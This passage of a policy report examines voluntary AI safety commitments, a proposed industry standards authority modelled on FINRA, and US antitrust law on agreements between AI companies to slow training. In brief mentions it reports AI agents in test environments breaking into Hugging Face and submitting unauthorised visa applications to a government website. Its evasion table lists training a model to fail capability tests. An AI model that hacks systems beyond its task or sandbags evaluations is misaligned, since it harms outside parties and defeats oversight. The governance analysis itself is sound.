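| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
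| Outside checks | External testers attack the model | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls |
| Oversight inside the company | A program for detecting insider threats, and support for trust and safety teams | A team that checks the controls, and an independent board committee |
| Reports | A public report for each significant new release in scope | Internal and external reviewers report to the board committee |
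| Cooperation | Work toward sharing information, and join a forum | Meet regularly to establish standards |
| Penalty for breaking the promise | None | None |
| If a law follows | The commitments last until regulation replaces them | The companies remain committed either way |

The Accord's main advance is that it covers training, whereas the 2023 reporting promise applied only to public releases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in OpenAI's test environment, a stage that controls beginning before release would cover.

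In other respects the Accord is narrower than the 2023 commitments. It has no separate promises on protecting model weights, marking AI-generated content or paying outsiders who report weaknesses. Companies that signed both texts formally still have those obligations, since the Accord's four layers are additional to any other precautions, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). This does not apply to xAI, which never signed the 2023 text.

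It is less clear whether the Accord is easier to verify. A good auditor can examine things that a company can't safely publish, such as how its monitoring works or how an attacker got past it. That would help verify the kind of promise for which the 2025 compliance study had the least evidence. But the public may learn less, because the Accord sends the auditor's findings to the board and, unlike the 2023 commitments, doesn't promise public reports.

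The value of the third layer also depends on what the auditor is hired to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. One company could hire a team for six months and give it access to training records, another could hire a consultant for a week to review its written procedures, and both could announce that they had an external auditor.

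Outsiders should at least be able to check the fourth layer, because listed companies normally describe their board committees in public filings. Investors can see whether a committee exists and who sits on it, but usually not what it discussed or whether it ever overruled management.

Neither the 2023 commitments nor the Accord has its own enforcement mechanism. National Law Review noted that no government action enforced the 2023 commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the Accord as lacking any formal enforcement mechanism and adds that some commentators question how strict and clear its controls are.

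The Accord may still give the FTC a somewhat better deception case than the 2023 text did. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". If a company repeated that claim to customers without ever having hired an auditor, the FTC could argue that the false claim affected what those customers bought.

The two administrations also differed on the need for legislation. In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said that managing the risks would require new laws. The Accord's statement that codification "may make sense" leaves open whether any law will follow.

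### Who signed and who stayed out

Four of the six signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other two, xAI and Nvidia, do not. The Forum's remaining members, Amazon and Microsoft, didn't sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting. Executives from the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir also attended, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

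The Accord's membership is better suited to an agreement on pace than the Forum's. All five frontier companies signed the Accord, while the Forum meets without xAI. The people who signed the Accord can also decide to postpone a training run, which most of the Forum's board cannot do. All five companies signed the Seoul commitments as well, but those did not provide for regular meetings.

Amazon and Microsoft would still be important to any agreement on pace. Both develop their own models and run data centers that other AI companies use, so they could help confirm how much computing power a company was using. Nvidia knows some of this too, because it sells the chips. But its commitments under the Accord concern controls on models, and it did not promise to report or restrict its sales.

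### What has happened since September

The third layer could have been useful early on. OpenAI was in the middle of its September training pause when Brockman signed the Accord, and it resumed training two days later, apparently on its own judgment. If the Accord had been working, an outside auditor would have assessed the new defenses and a board committee would have read the assessment before training resumed.

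OpenAI has since done the most to name its outside assessors, through its November agreements with METR and three other organizations. Anthropic also has embedded evaluators, but Amodei had promised them more than two weeks before he signed the Accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia do not appear to have named an auditor in response to the Accord.

There is even less to report on board committees and meetings. None of the six appears to have announced a new committee under the Accord or published a standard that the signatories agreed on. OpenAI's board has had a Safety and Security Committee since 2024, so the company could meet much of the fourth layer without changing anything.

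Most of the visible activity has come from the government. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and gave it 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the group would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

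After the first meeting, in mid-October, Clayton said the Force had set out "a protocol and path" to ensure companies implement the Accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), which quoted him, did not describe the protocol. The Force also adopted a charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use technology; and the control and accountability of models.

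The Force's membership makes it unlikely to advocate a slowdown. Sacks, who called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, co-chairs the science council and also takes part in the Force as an outsider. The Force must also examine the consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who could act against misleading safety claims, is one of the Force's three vice chairs and so is involved in following up on the companies' promises.

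Incident reporting has received the most attention. The reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes a case Clayton used to explain why. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Clayton said the government told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat.

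That response suggests how the government may handle failures for now. Officials can call a company, tell it to fix the problem and embarrass it in public. Companies that depend on good relations with the government will often comply. But a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want to know what happens if Anthropic refuses, which the Accord doesn't specify.

The Force's critics want a firmer legal basis. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. In November she released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum federal rules and treat recursive self-improvement as its own category of catastrophic risk. California officials also proposed independent monitors at AI companies and emergency shutdowns, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These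 proposals go well beyond writing the four layers into law, since a company can satisfy the Accord without giving anyone else the power to shut down a model.

Safety legislation has become more likely since September because of Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article that Ya Libnan ran on December 2, reported no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September essay.

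### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the companies' own body came from Demis Hassabis, who in July 2026 proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. He also raised the possibility of it coordinating slowdowns. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

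The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei published his call to slow down, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, so the talks were not a response to it. They had more experience working together than any other group of frontier companies, since all three had co-founded the Frontier Model Forum and shared information about distillation.

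By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and were considering well-known people for chief executive. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. These details come from unnamed sources and follow-up reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). As of early December, none of the three companies appears to have confirmed a launch.

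Certified auditors would fill a gap in the Accord. If every signatory hired an auditor from the same approved list and the auditors applied the same tests, a good result at OpenAI would mean roughly the same as a good result at Google. This would also help the companies apply the conditional promises in their safety frameworks, which depend on knowing whether rivals' safeguards are comparable.

Longer required tests would delay all three members' releases equally, but the three could fall behind Meta and xAI. A body that coordinated slowdowns, as Hassabis suggested, would also need rules about training, which the reported plans don't include.

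Meta's opposition is therefore a serious problem. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the body. Two weeks later he signed the Accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. He may object to this body, or to rules written mainly by three of his competitors, rather than to common standards in general. The Accord's meetings at least give Meta and xAI seats from the start.

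The companies originally wanted the federal government to oversee the authority. That plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead with a private version. The loss of federal oversight matters because FINRA could not do its job without it.

### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms. It gets its money mainly from its industry, as the Frontier Model Forum does, but it also has legal authority, which the Forum lacks.

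The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires firms that buy and sell securities for the public to belong to a registered securities association, with narrow exceptions. In practice that means FINRA, so most brokerages can argue against a rule they dislike but can't avoid it by leaving.

FINRA also inspects its members and can demand records and testimony from them. If a firm breaks the rules, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it, and can bar individuals from the industry. Expulsion is a strong threat because a broker that can't belong to FINRA generally can't do business with the public.

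The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules, most of which need its approval, and inspects FINRA's operations. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can therefore step in if FINRA is too lenient with its members or treats one of them unfairly.

In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional to let a private body put a firm out of business without prior government review. If Congress gave an AI authority the power to stop a company from operating, it would probably need to have a government agency supervise that authority too.

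The table sets FINRA's powers against what is known of the planned authority.

| Power | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for most brokers | Voluntary, with three companies planning it |
| Inspection | Can demand records and testimony from members | Would certify outside auditors. Any right to demand records would have to come from the members' agreement. |
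| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion and bans on individuals | Enforcement powers not set out |
| Effect of expulsion | The firm generally can't deal with the public | The company could keep training and selling models |
| Supervising agency | SEC | None planned |

A private authority could make up for some of this by contract. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each deposit a large sum and agree to forfeit it if they broke a rule, or give auditors the right to inspect their records. These terms would bind only the companies that signed, and a member could still leave when the contract allowed it.

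Membership could also become valuable enough that companies would join without a law requiring it. Until 1983, brokers could avoid joining FINRA's predecessor by accepting direct supervision from the SEC. Many had a commercial reason to join anyway, because members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. Companies such as xAI and Meta could have a similar reason to join an AI authority if insurers charged its members less, or if the federal government bought models only from companies with a certified auditor.

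### A precedent for limiting growth

FINRA mostly regulates how brokers treat customers and handle money, but one of its rules limits how fast a firm can grow without approval. A member must apply for approval before it makes a material change to its business, but it can expand by a set amount each year without applying. For example, a brokerage with 100 people involved in sales can normally add up to 30 within a year. To add 60, it has to show that it can supervise the larger business.

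An AI authority could apply the same principle to training. A company could increase the computing power of its largest run by a set percentage each year without asking permission. To exceed that limit, it would have to show that its monitoring and security were good enough for a more capable model. This resembles Hassabis's idea of a body that coordinates slowdowns, but each company would slow down only until its safeguards caught up, and they would not all have to stop on a single date.

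The comparison with FINRA is limited because sales staff are easy to count, while computing power is an imperfect measure of how capable a model will be. METR found that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's recent speedup, so a limit on compute alone could have missed it. FINRA's power to refuse an expansion also rests on the law, which requires the firm to be a member. A private AI authority would have to rely on Anthropic to accept a refusal voluntarily.

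### The case for and against a FINRA for AI

Supporters can point first to expertise and speed. Companies know more than legislators about how their models fail, and an industry-funded authority could pay specialists whom a government agency might struggle to hire. It could also revise tests as soon as they became too easy for models, as most of Anthropic's quick biological tests have become.

A private authority could also start work before Congress acts. If it developed good tests and trained auditors, a later law could make membership compulsory and put an agency in charge. Something like this happened with brokers, but it took more than four decades, from the founding of FINRA's predecessor in 1939 to the 1983 change. Under Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover, the industry had only 6 to 12 months.

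Federal supervision may also still be possible. Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, and he has cited the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. His Force could recommend a federally supervised version of the authority in February, although the September draft order failed inside the same administration.

Critics worry that the leading companies would write rules that suit them. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for regulation that protects them from competition. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that auditing "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. If an audit cost $20 million a year, for instance, a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 40 percent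 of its revenue on it, while OpenAI would spend a far smaller share.

The authority could address much of this by exempting small developers or basing fees on developers' size, as FINRA does for some of its fees. Safety advocates would accept only some exemptions, because small models can also be dangerous, particularly when anyone can download and alter them. The exemptions would also affect how much competition the leading developers face, which is a good reason for someone else to set them.

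The small number of frontier companies is a deeper difficulty. FINRA can expel one of its more than 3,000 brokers without much effect on its budget or on the supply of brokers. If a standards authority with three members expelled one, it would lose a large share of its money and of its access to frontier models. The expelled company would also no longer be bound by the rules it had broken. Each member would know this, so a threat to expel Google would not be very believable.

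A small membership makes it easier to notice when one company misbehaves, and a supervising agency could decide on penalties instead of competitors. Independent directors would also help, but they could not force a company to remain a member. Amodei, whose company is helping to plan the authority, wrote in November that the only way to ensure universal compliance "is to mandate it in law".

Even a regulator with FINRA's powers can miss major misconduct. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage many times without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's authority. An AI authority whose standards covered only testing before release would similarly miss models that companies use only internally.

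## Whether US antitrust law allows an agreement on pace

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to set standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an authority that would also set standards. These companies compete with each other, so antitrust law limits what they may agree on. It allows a lot of joint work on safety. An agreement to delay training would be much riskier legally, and the companies could not remove that risk without the government's help.

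### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Read literally, it would ban most business contracts, since every contract restricts what the parties can do. The Supreme Court therefore interprets it as banning only unreasonable restraints.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements between separate companies, so Anthropic can decide on its own to postpone a training run without violating it. If Anthropic and Google agree to postpone their training runs, a court may have to decide whether the agreement is unreasonable. A plaintiff can prove an unsigned agreement from emails, meetings and behavior that would make little sense if the companies hadn't agreed.

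Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because they almost always harm competition. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. If two bakeries agree that each will bake only 100 loaves a day to raise the price of bread, they break the law even if the price never rises, and a good reason is no defense.

Courts weigh most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. If the two bakeries share the cost of a machine that tests flour for contamination, they will probably win, because each still decides how much to bake and what to charge.

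A company that makes an illegal agreement can be fined up to $100 million, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years, though the Justice Department normally brings criminal charges only over agreements that courts treat as automatically illegal. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If an illegal delay cost each of 10 million subscribers $5, their losses would total $50 million and the companies could owe $150 million.

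### Four kinds of cooperation

The table ranks four kinds of cooperation between AI companies by legal risk.

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A shared safety test | Rule of reason, low risk | Agreeing on what each company must do with its results |
| Exchange of threat data | Rule of reason, low risk | Adding costs, customers or product plans |
| A common release standard | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Letting leading companies write rules that keep rivals out |
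| An agreed delay in training | Possibly condemned outright, high risk | Delaying without any joint project that requires it |

Suppose five companies jointly pay for a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Each company runs the test, sees its own result and decides when to release its model. A court would have little to object to, because the companies still compete on speed, quality and price, and they get a better test for less money.

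The Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law, addressed threat data in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the statement covered technical material such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The agencies thought companies could usually share this material without antitrust problems, unlike information about prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

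The account data that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange to stop distillation is mostly technical, but it also concerns paying customers. The companies are at less legal risk if each decides for itself whether to block an account, because an agreement to refuse the same customers could look like a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn outright.

A common release standard affects the market more directly. In an example from the law firm Holland & Knight, the developer of a model that can attack software on its own at a certain success rate would need particular safety certifications before developing or deploying it further. Courts usually weigh standards under the rule of reason because buyers benefit from knowing that a product has passed such a check. But aicentral's blog post *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a threshold also influences when its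 rivals' models can clear it.

That has happened with other safety standards. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), officials of a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped arrange a letter from the society that cast doubt on a rival's device. The company then used the letter to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it was a nonprofit that wrote safety codes.

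An agreed delay in training carries the most legal risk of the four, because the companies would be agreeing on how fast to improve the products they sell. Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat this as a limit on output. It contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own schedule. A court would view the joint investment much more favorably.

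The Justice Department has challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In 1969 it sued the large American car manufacturers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to hold back the development and installation of pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as joint research on a public problem. They settled without a trial, so no court decided whether such an agreement was illegal.

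It is also uncertain whether a court would condemn an agreement to delay AI training outright. Courts usually do that only when long experience with a type of agreement shows that it harms competition, and they have no experience with pacing agreements between AI companies. If a court used the rule of reason instead, the companies could try to justify the delay, but they would have to persuade the court that safety is a benefit that counts under that rule.

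### Why a safety motive may not be enough

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to an agreement on pace. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed buildings and bridges.

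The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the society was right about the danger. It held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable. Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition generally serves the public, and an industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for one.

The usual argument for pacing is very similar. The companies say that competition makes each of them move too fast to be safe, so they should agree to compete less. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert also worried that accepting safety as a justification would lead other industries to claim their own social benefits.

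A second decision shows that sympathetic motives don't help much either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that better pay would give defendants better lawyers, but the Supreme Court condemned the boycott outright.

AI companies could argue that a delay increases what customers get over time, which is a better argument than the engineers made. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so their customers lose the products too. As an invented example, suppose the industry produces $100 billion of value a year at full speed, with a 20 percent yearly risk of a disaster that closes it down. It would last five years on average and produce about $500 billion in total. If it slowed down and produced $80 billion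 a year with a 5 percent yearly risk, it would last 20 years on average and produce about $1.6 trillion.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, offers some support for this approach. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason even though the colleges had agreed to restrict output, because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between its teams. AI companies could similarly argue that a lasting market for frontier models requires some agreement on speed.

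The argument is credible but would probably fail for an open-ended slowdown. The colleges lost because their limits went further than the league needed. AI companies would have to prove the size of a risk that experts disagree widely about, and explain why a shared test or separate decisions to slow down wouldn't be enough. A judge could still see the argument as a more sophisticated way of saying that competition is too dangerous.

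A short delay tied to a joint safety project has better prospects. For example, five companies might install a new monitoring system together and agree not to start any run above a certain size until the system works, for up to six weeks. The delay would support a project that courts would allow on its own. The companies would still have to show that they needed the delay and that six weeks wasn't longer than necessary.

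### Five legal routes

Companies could reduce the risk in five ways, but most of these routes work much better for practices than for pace.

| Route | What it covers | Protection against customers' lawsuits | Would it cover a training delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and production, and some standards work | Lower damages | Almost certainly not |
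| Justice Department business review letter | A specific plan that companies submit | None, though it may persuade a judge | Only if the department accepted the plan |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Cooperation for national defense | A legal defense | Possibly, but nobody has tried it |
| New statutory safe harbor | Whatever Congress specifies | As strong as Congress makes it | If Congress includes it |
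| Government rule | Conduct that the rule requires | Strong for companies that comply | Yes, if the rule limits pace |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will weigh a joint research project under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC also owe only actual damages if they lose, which in the earlier example would be $50 million instead of $150 million. But the act generally excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research, such as an agreement not to start the next training run, unless the restriction is needed to protect confidential information or the project's results.

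The act could still help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It protects organizations that develop voluntary standards through an open and balanced process, but not the companies taking part. An authority run by three companies would have to open its process to qualify.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described to it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. This route suits shared tests and release standards because officials can examine the actual terms. It is less useful for a controversial agreement because the department can change its mind, and states and customers can sue anyway. Mondaq notes that agency guidance can still influence judges in such cases.

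In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their more general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to aicentral, the guidelines had described types of cooperation that the agencies would not normally challenge. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when aicentral's post was written. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested a market-share threshold of 25 percent for research collaborations. The leading AI companies' combined share would almost certainly exceed that.

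The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It allows the president or his delegate to arrange voluntary agreements between companies when there is a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The attorney general has to find that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't work, and government officials supervise the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defense against antitrust claims. During the Covid pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

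The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to prevent AI agents from attacking it might qualify. But the government has mainly used these agreements to get more supplies to people who need them, and a pacing agreement would do the opposite. The Trump administration would also have to sponsor the agreement, which seems unlikely given the president's opposition to slowing AI development.

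Congress could create an antitrust safe harbor for AI. The safe harbor could protect only conversations about safety, or it could also protect an agreed delay if an agency approved the terms and duration. A safe harbor for conversations would let companies discuss a slowdown but not agree to one, unless Congress explicitly allowed such agreements.

A government rule avoids the antitrust problem because companies can obey it without agreeing with each other. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait would therefore need no exemption if Congress imposed it. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors can also generally lobby together for such a law without violating antitrust law, even if it would restrict competition.

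Informal approval from the White House gives companies much weaker legal protection than any of these routes. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies said that federal officials knew of and accepted their program to support gasoline prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval, even if given, would not have protected them. Trump's signature on the Accord therefore doesn't allow the companies to agree on a training delay at its meetings.

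### What the companies asked for

In September, Amodei said the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but wouldn't have to take part in the companies' discussions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. An agency could promise not to sue over such conversations, but only Congress can create an exemption that also stops customers from suing.

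Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption was about making AI development safer and giving the public confidence in it. Companies can do much of that without agreeing on speed, so he wasn't necessarily disagreeing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that month that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he compared this work to safety cooperation between airlines.

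OpenAI has since moved closer to proposing an agreement on pace. Ya Libnan reported that on November 30, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. If the companies adopted these limits by themselves, Altman's September statement would no longer resolve the antitrust question.

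### How the agencies responded

FTC chairman Ferguson objected in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. His concern about the combination is reasonable, because a company could help write rules that are expensive for smaller rivals to follow and then use the exemption to compete less with its larger rivals.

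The Justice Department was more open to discussion. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on September 17 that the department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to address AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern and said none had asked for one. Trump has nominated Adam Candeub to lead the antitrust division, so its approach may change.

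*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have done this after Woodward spoke, or they may have gone to other officials. A broad exemption goes considerably further than the narrow waiver Amodei had requested in public.

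Two former officials who enforced antitrust law under Biden also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, said that existing laws covered dangerous and untested products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety cooperation. Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a similar view in November but wanted clearer guidance. One supported government regulation instead, saying that the leading developers had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public.

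These answers are convincing for tests and threat data, but they offer little guidance on what companies should do if safety requires several of them to slow down together. Mondaq makes the same distinction, noting that the 2014 guidance doesn't necessarily settle questions about development pace or release dates.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (xAI) and Google in federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their central claim is that the companies agreed to slow development and that this will make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

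The subscribers say the agreement took shape mainly on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals. They also cite the July statement by employees of the frontier companies as evidence that coordination had begun earlier. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. They say the companies took a "shortcut" by choosing "collective restraint" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

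The public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because none of the executives named a speed, a date or a training run. The July statement asked the government to support tools for pacing, and the law generally protects such requests. The subscribers would have a stronger case if internal messages showed that the companies had privately agreed on terms.

They also have to show that they lost something. The companies kept releasing models throughout the autumn, and the pauses that did occur have plausible explanations other than an agreement. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a case where consumers claimed that Google's search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers might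 find it easier to provide such evidence if a company's records showed that it had postponed a specific model under an agreement.

The subscribers therefore seem likely to lose unless they find private communications that support their claim. The case was still at an early stage according to Legal 500's November 8 update, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

### The bills in Congress

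Senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress was still negotiating the final bill at the end of November, and it is unclear whether the exemption remained in it. No AI antitrust exemption appears to have become law.

Bills that would impose rules directly had not passed either. Tam's *United States* describes bipartisan proposals for independent audits, testing before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Audits don't limit the pace of development, but they could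 make a later limit easier to enforce.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could still veto a bill, and they would need Republican votes to override him.

### Deterrent or excuse?

Antitrust law deters the companies from agreeing on pace. They faced a lawsuit within a week of publicly discussing a slowdown, before any agreed terms were public. A signed agreement to delay training would give plaintiffs much better evidence. A lawyer advising Google could reasonably tell it not to join the talks.

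Even proposing an agreement can be legally risky. In 2006, the FTC accused Valassis, which printed advertising inserts, of using a public call with investors to invite its main rival to end a price war. The FTC treated the invitation itself as illegal, and Valassis settled. An AI executive who announced that his company would delay its next model for three months if OpenAI did the same could run a similar risk, although the cases would differ because his motive would be safety.

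Antitrust law is mostly a poor excuse for not cooperating on practices. The companies already share threat data, have tested each other's models and are planning a standards body. The lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The companies were already unsure in April how much distillation data they could share, yet Woodward said five months later that no frontier company had requested a meeting. A company that seriously wanted to know the limits could have submitted a plan and asked for a business review letter.

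Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and call the request for an exemption a ruse. That is too harsh as a general judgment, since agreeing on pace carries a real legal risk and Anthropic delayed a training run without waiting for protection. But the companies do have a commercial interest in an exemption, which could let them cut costs together or keep smaller rivals behind. It is easier to believe they want it for safety if they ask for a narrower exemption and accept more supervision.

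A company can generally slow down on its own, let outsiders verify its training schedule or support a legal speed limit without an antitrust exemption, so antitrust law doesn't explain why a company hasn't done these things. Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so an exemption would not have brought Meta into an agreement.

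## What an agreement on pace would have to measure, check and punish

Even with an antitrust exemption, the companies would have to agree on what to limit, how to detect violations, and how to punish them. Researchers and companies published several detailed proposals in the second half of 2026. A start date for training is the easiest limit to check, but it may also slow development the least.

### Four things to limit

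| Limit | How to measure it | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Count the operations in a run, using the model's size and data or the chip records | Find more efficient methods, rent chips elsewhere, or do more of the work outside the run |
| Start date of a training run | Compare the agreed date with the company's records of which jobs its chips ran | Call the run an experiment, or keep training an older model |
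| Capability checkpoints | Test the model at set points during training | Test it badly, or train it to fail the tests |
| A wait before using a model in research | Compare the date training ended with records of who used the model | Put off declaring the model finished, or call the research safety work |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and an evaluator can estimate it in two ways. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that gives about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by their average speed and the time they ran. If 50,000 chips each average 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run should take about 70 days. If the records show that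 they ran for 140 days, the company would need to explain the difference.

The main weakness of a compute limit is that training methods improve. If a company doubles its efficiency, it can stay under the same limit and train a model that would once have needed twice the compute. It can also put more chips into the experiments that produce better methods.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes limiting the share of a company's total compute used to make models more capable, including compute for experiments. The company would log every job on its chips, classify each one, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, capabilities research falls from about two thirds of compute to one fifth, and the share serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Because the chips would keep earning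 money, companies should find this limit easier to accept than one that leaves chips idle.

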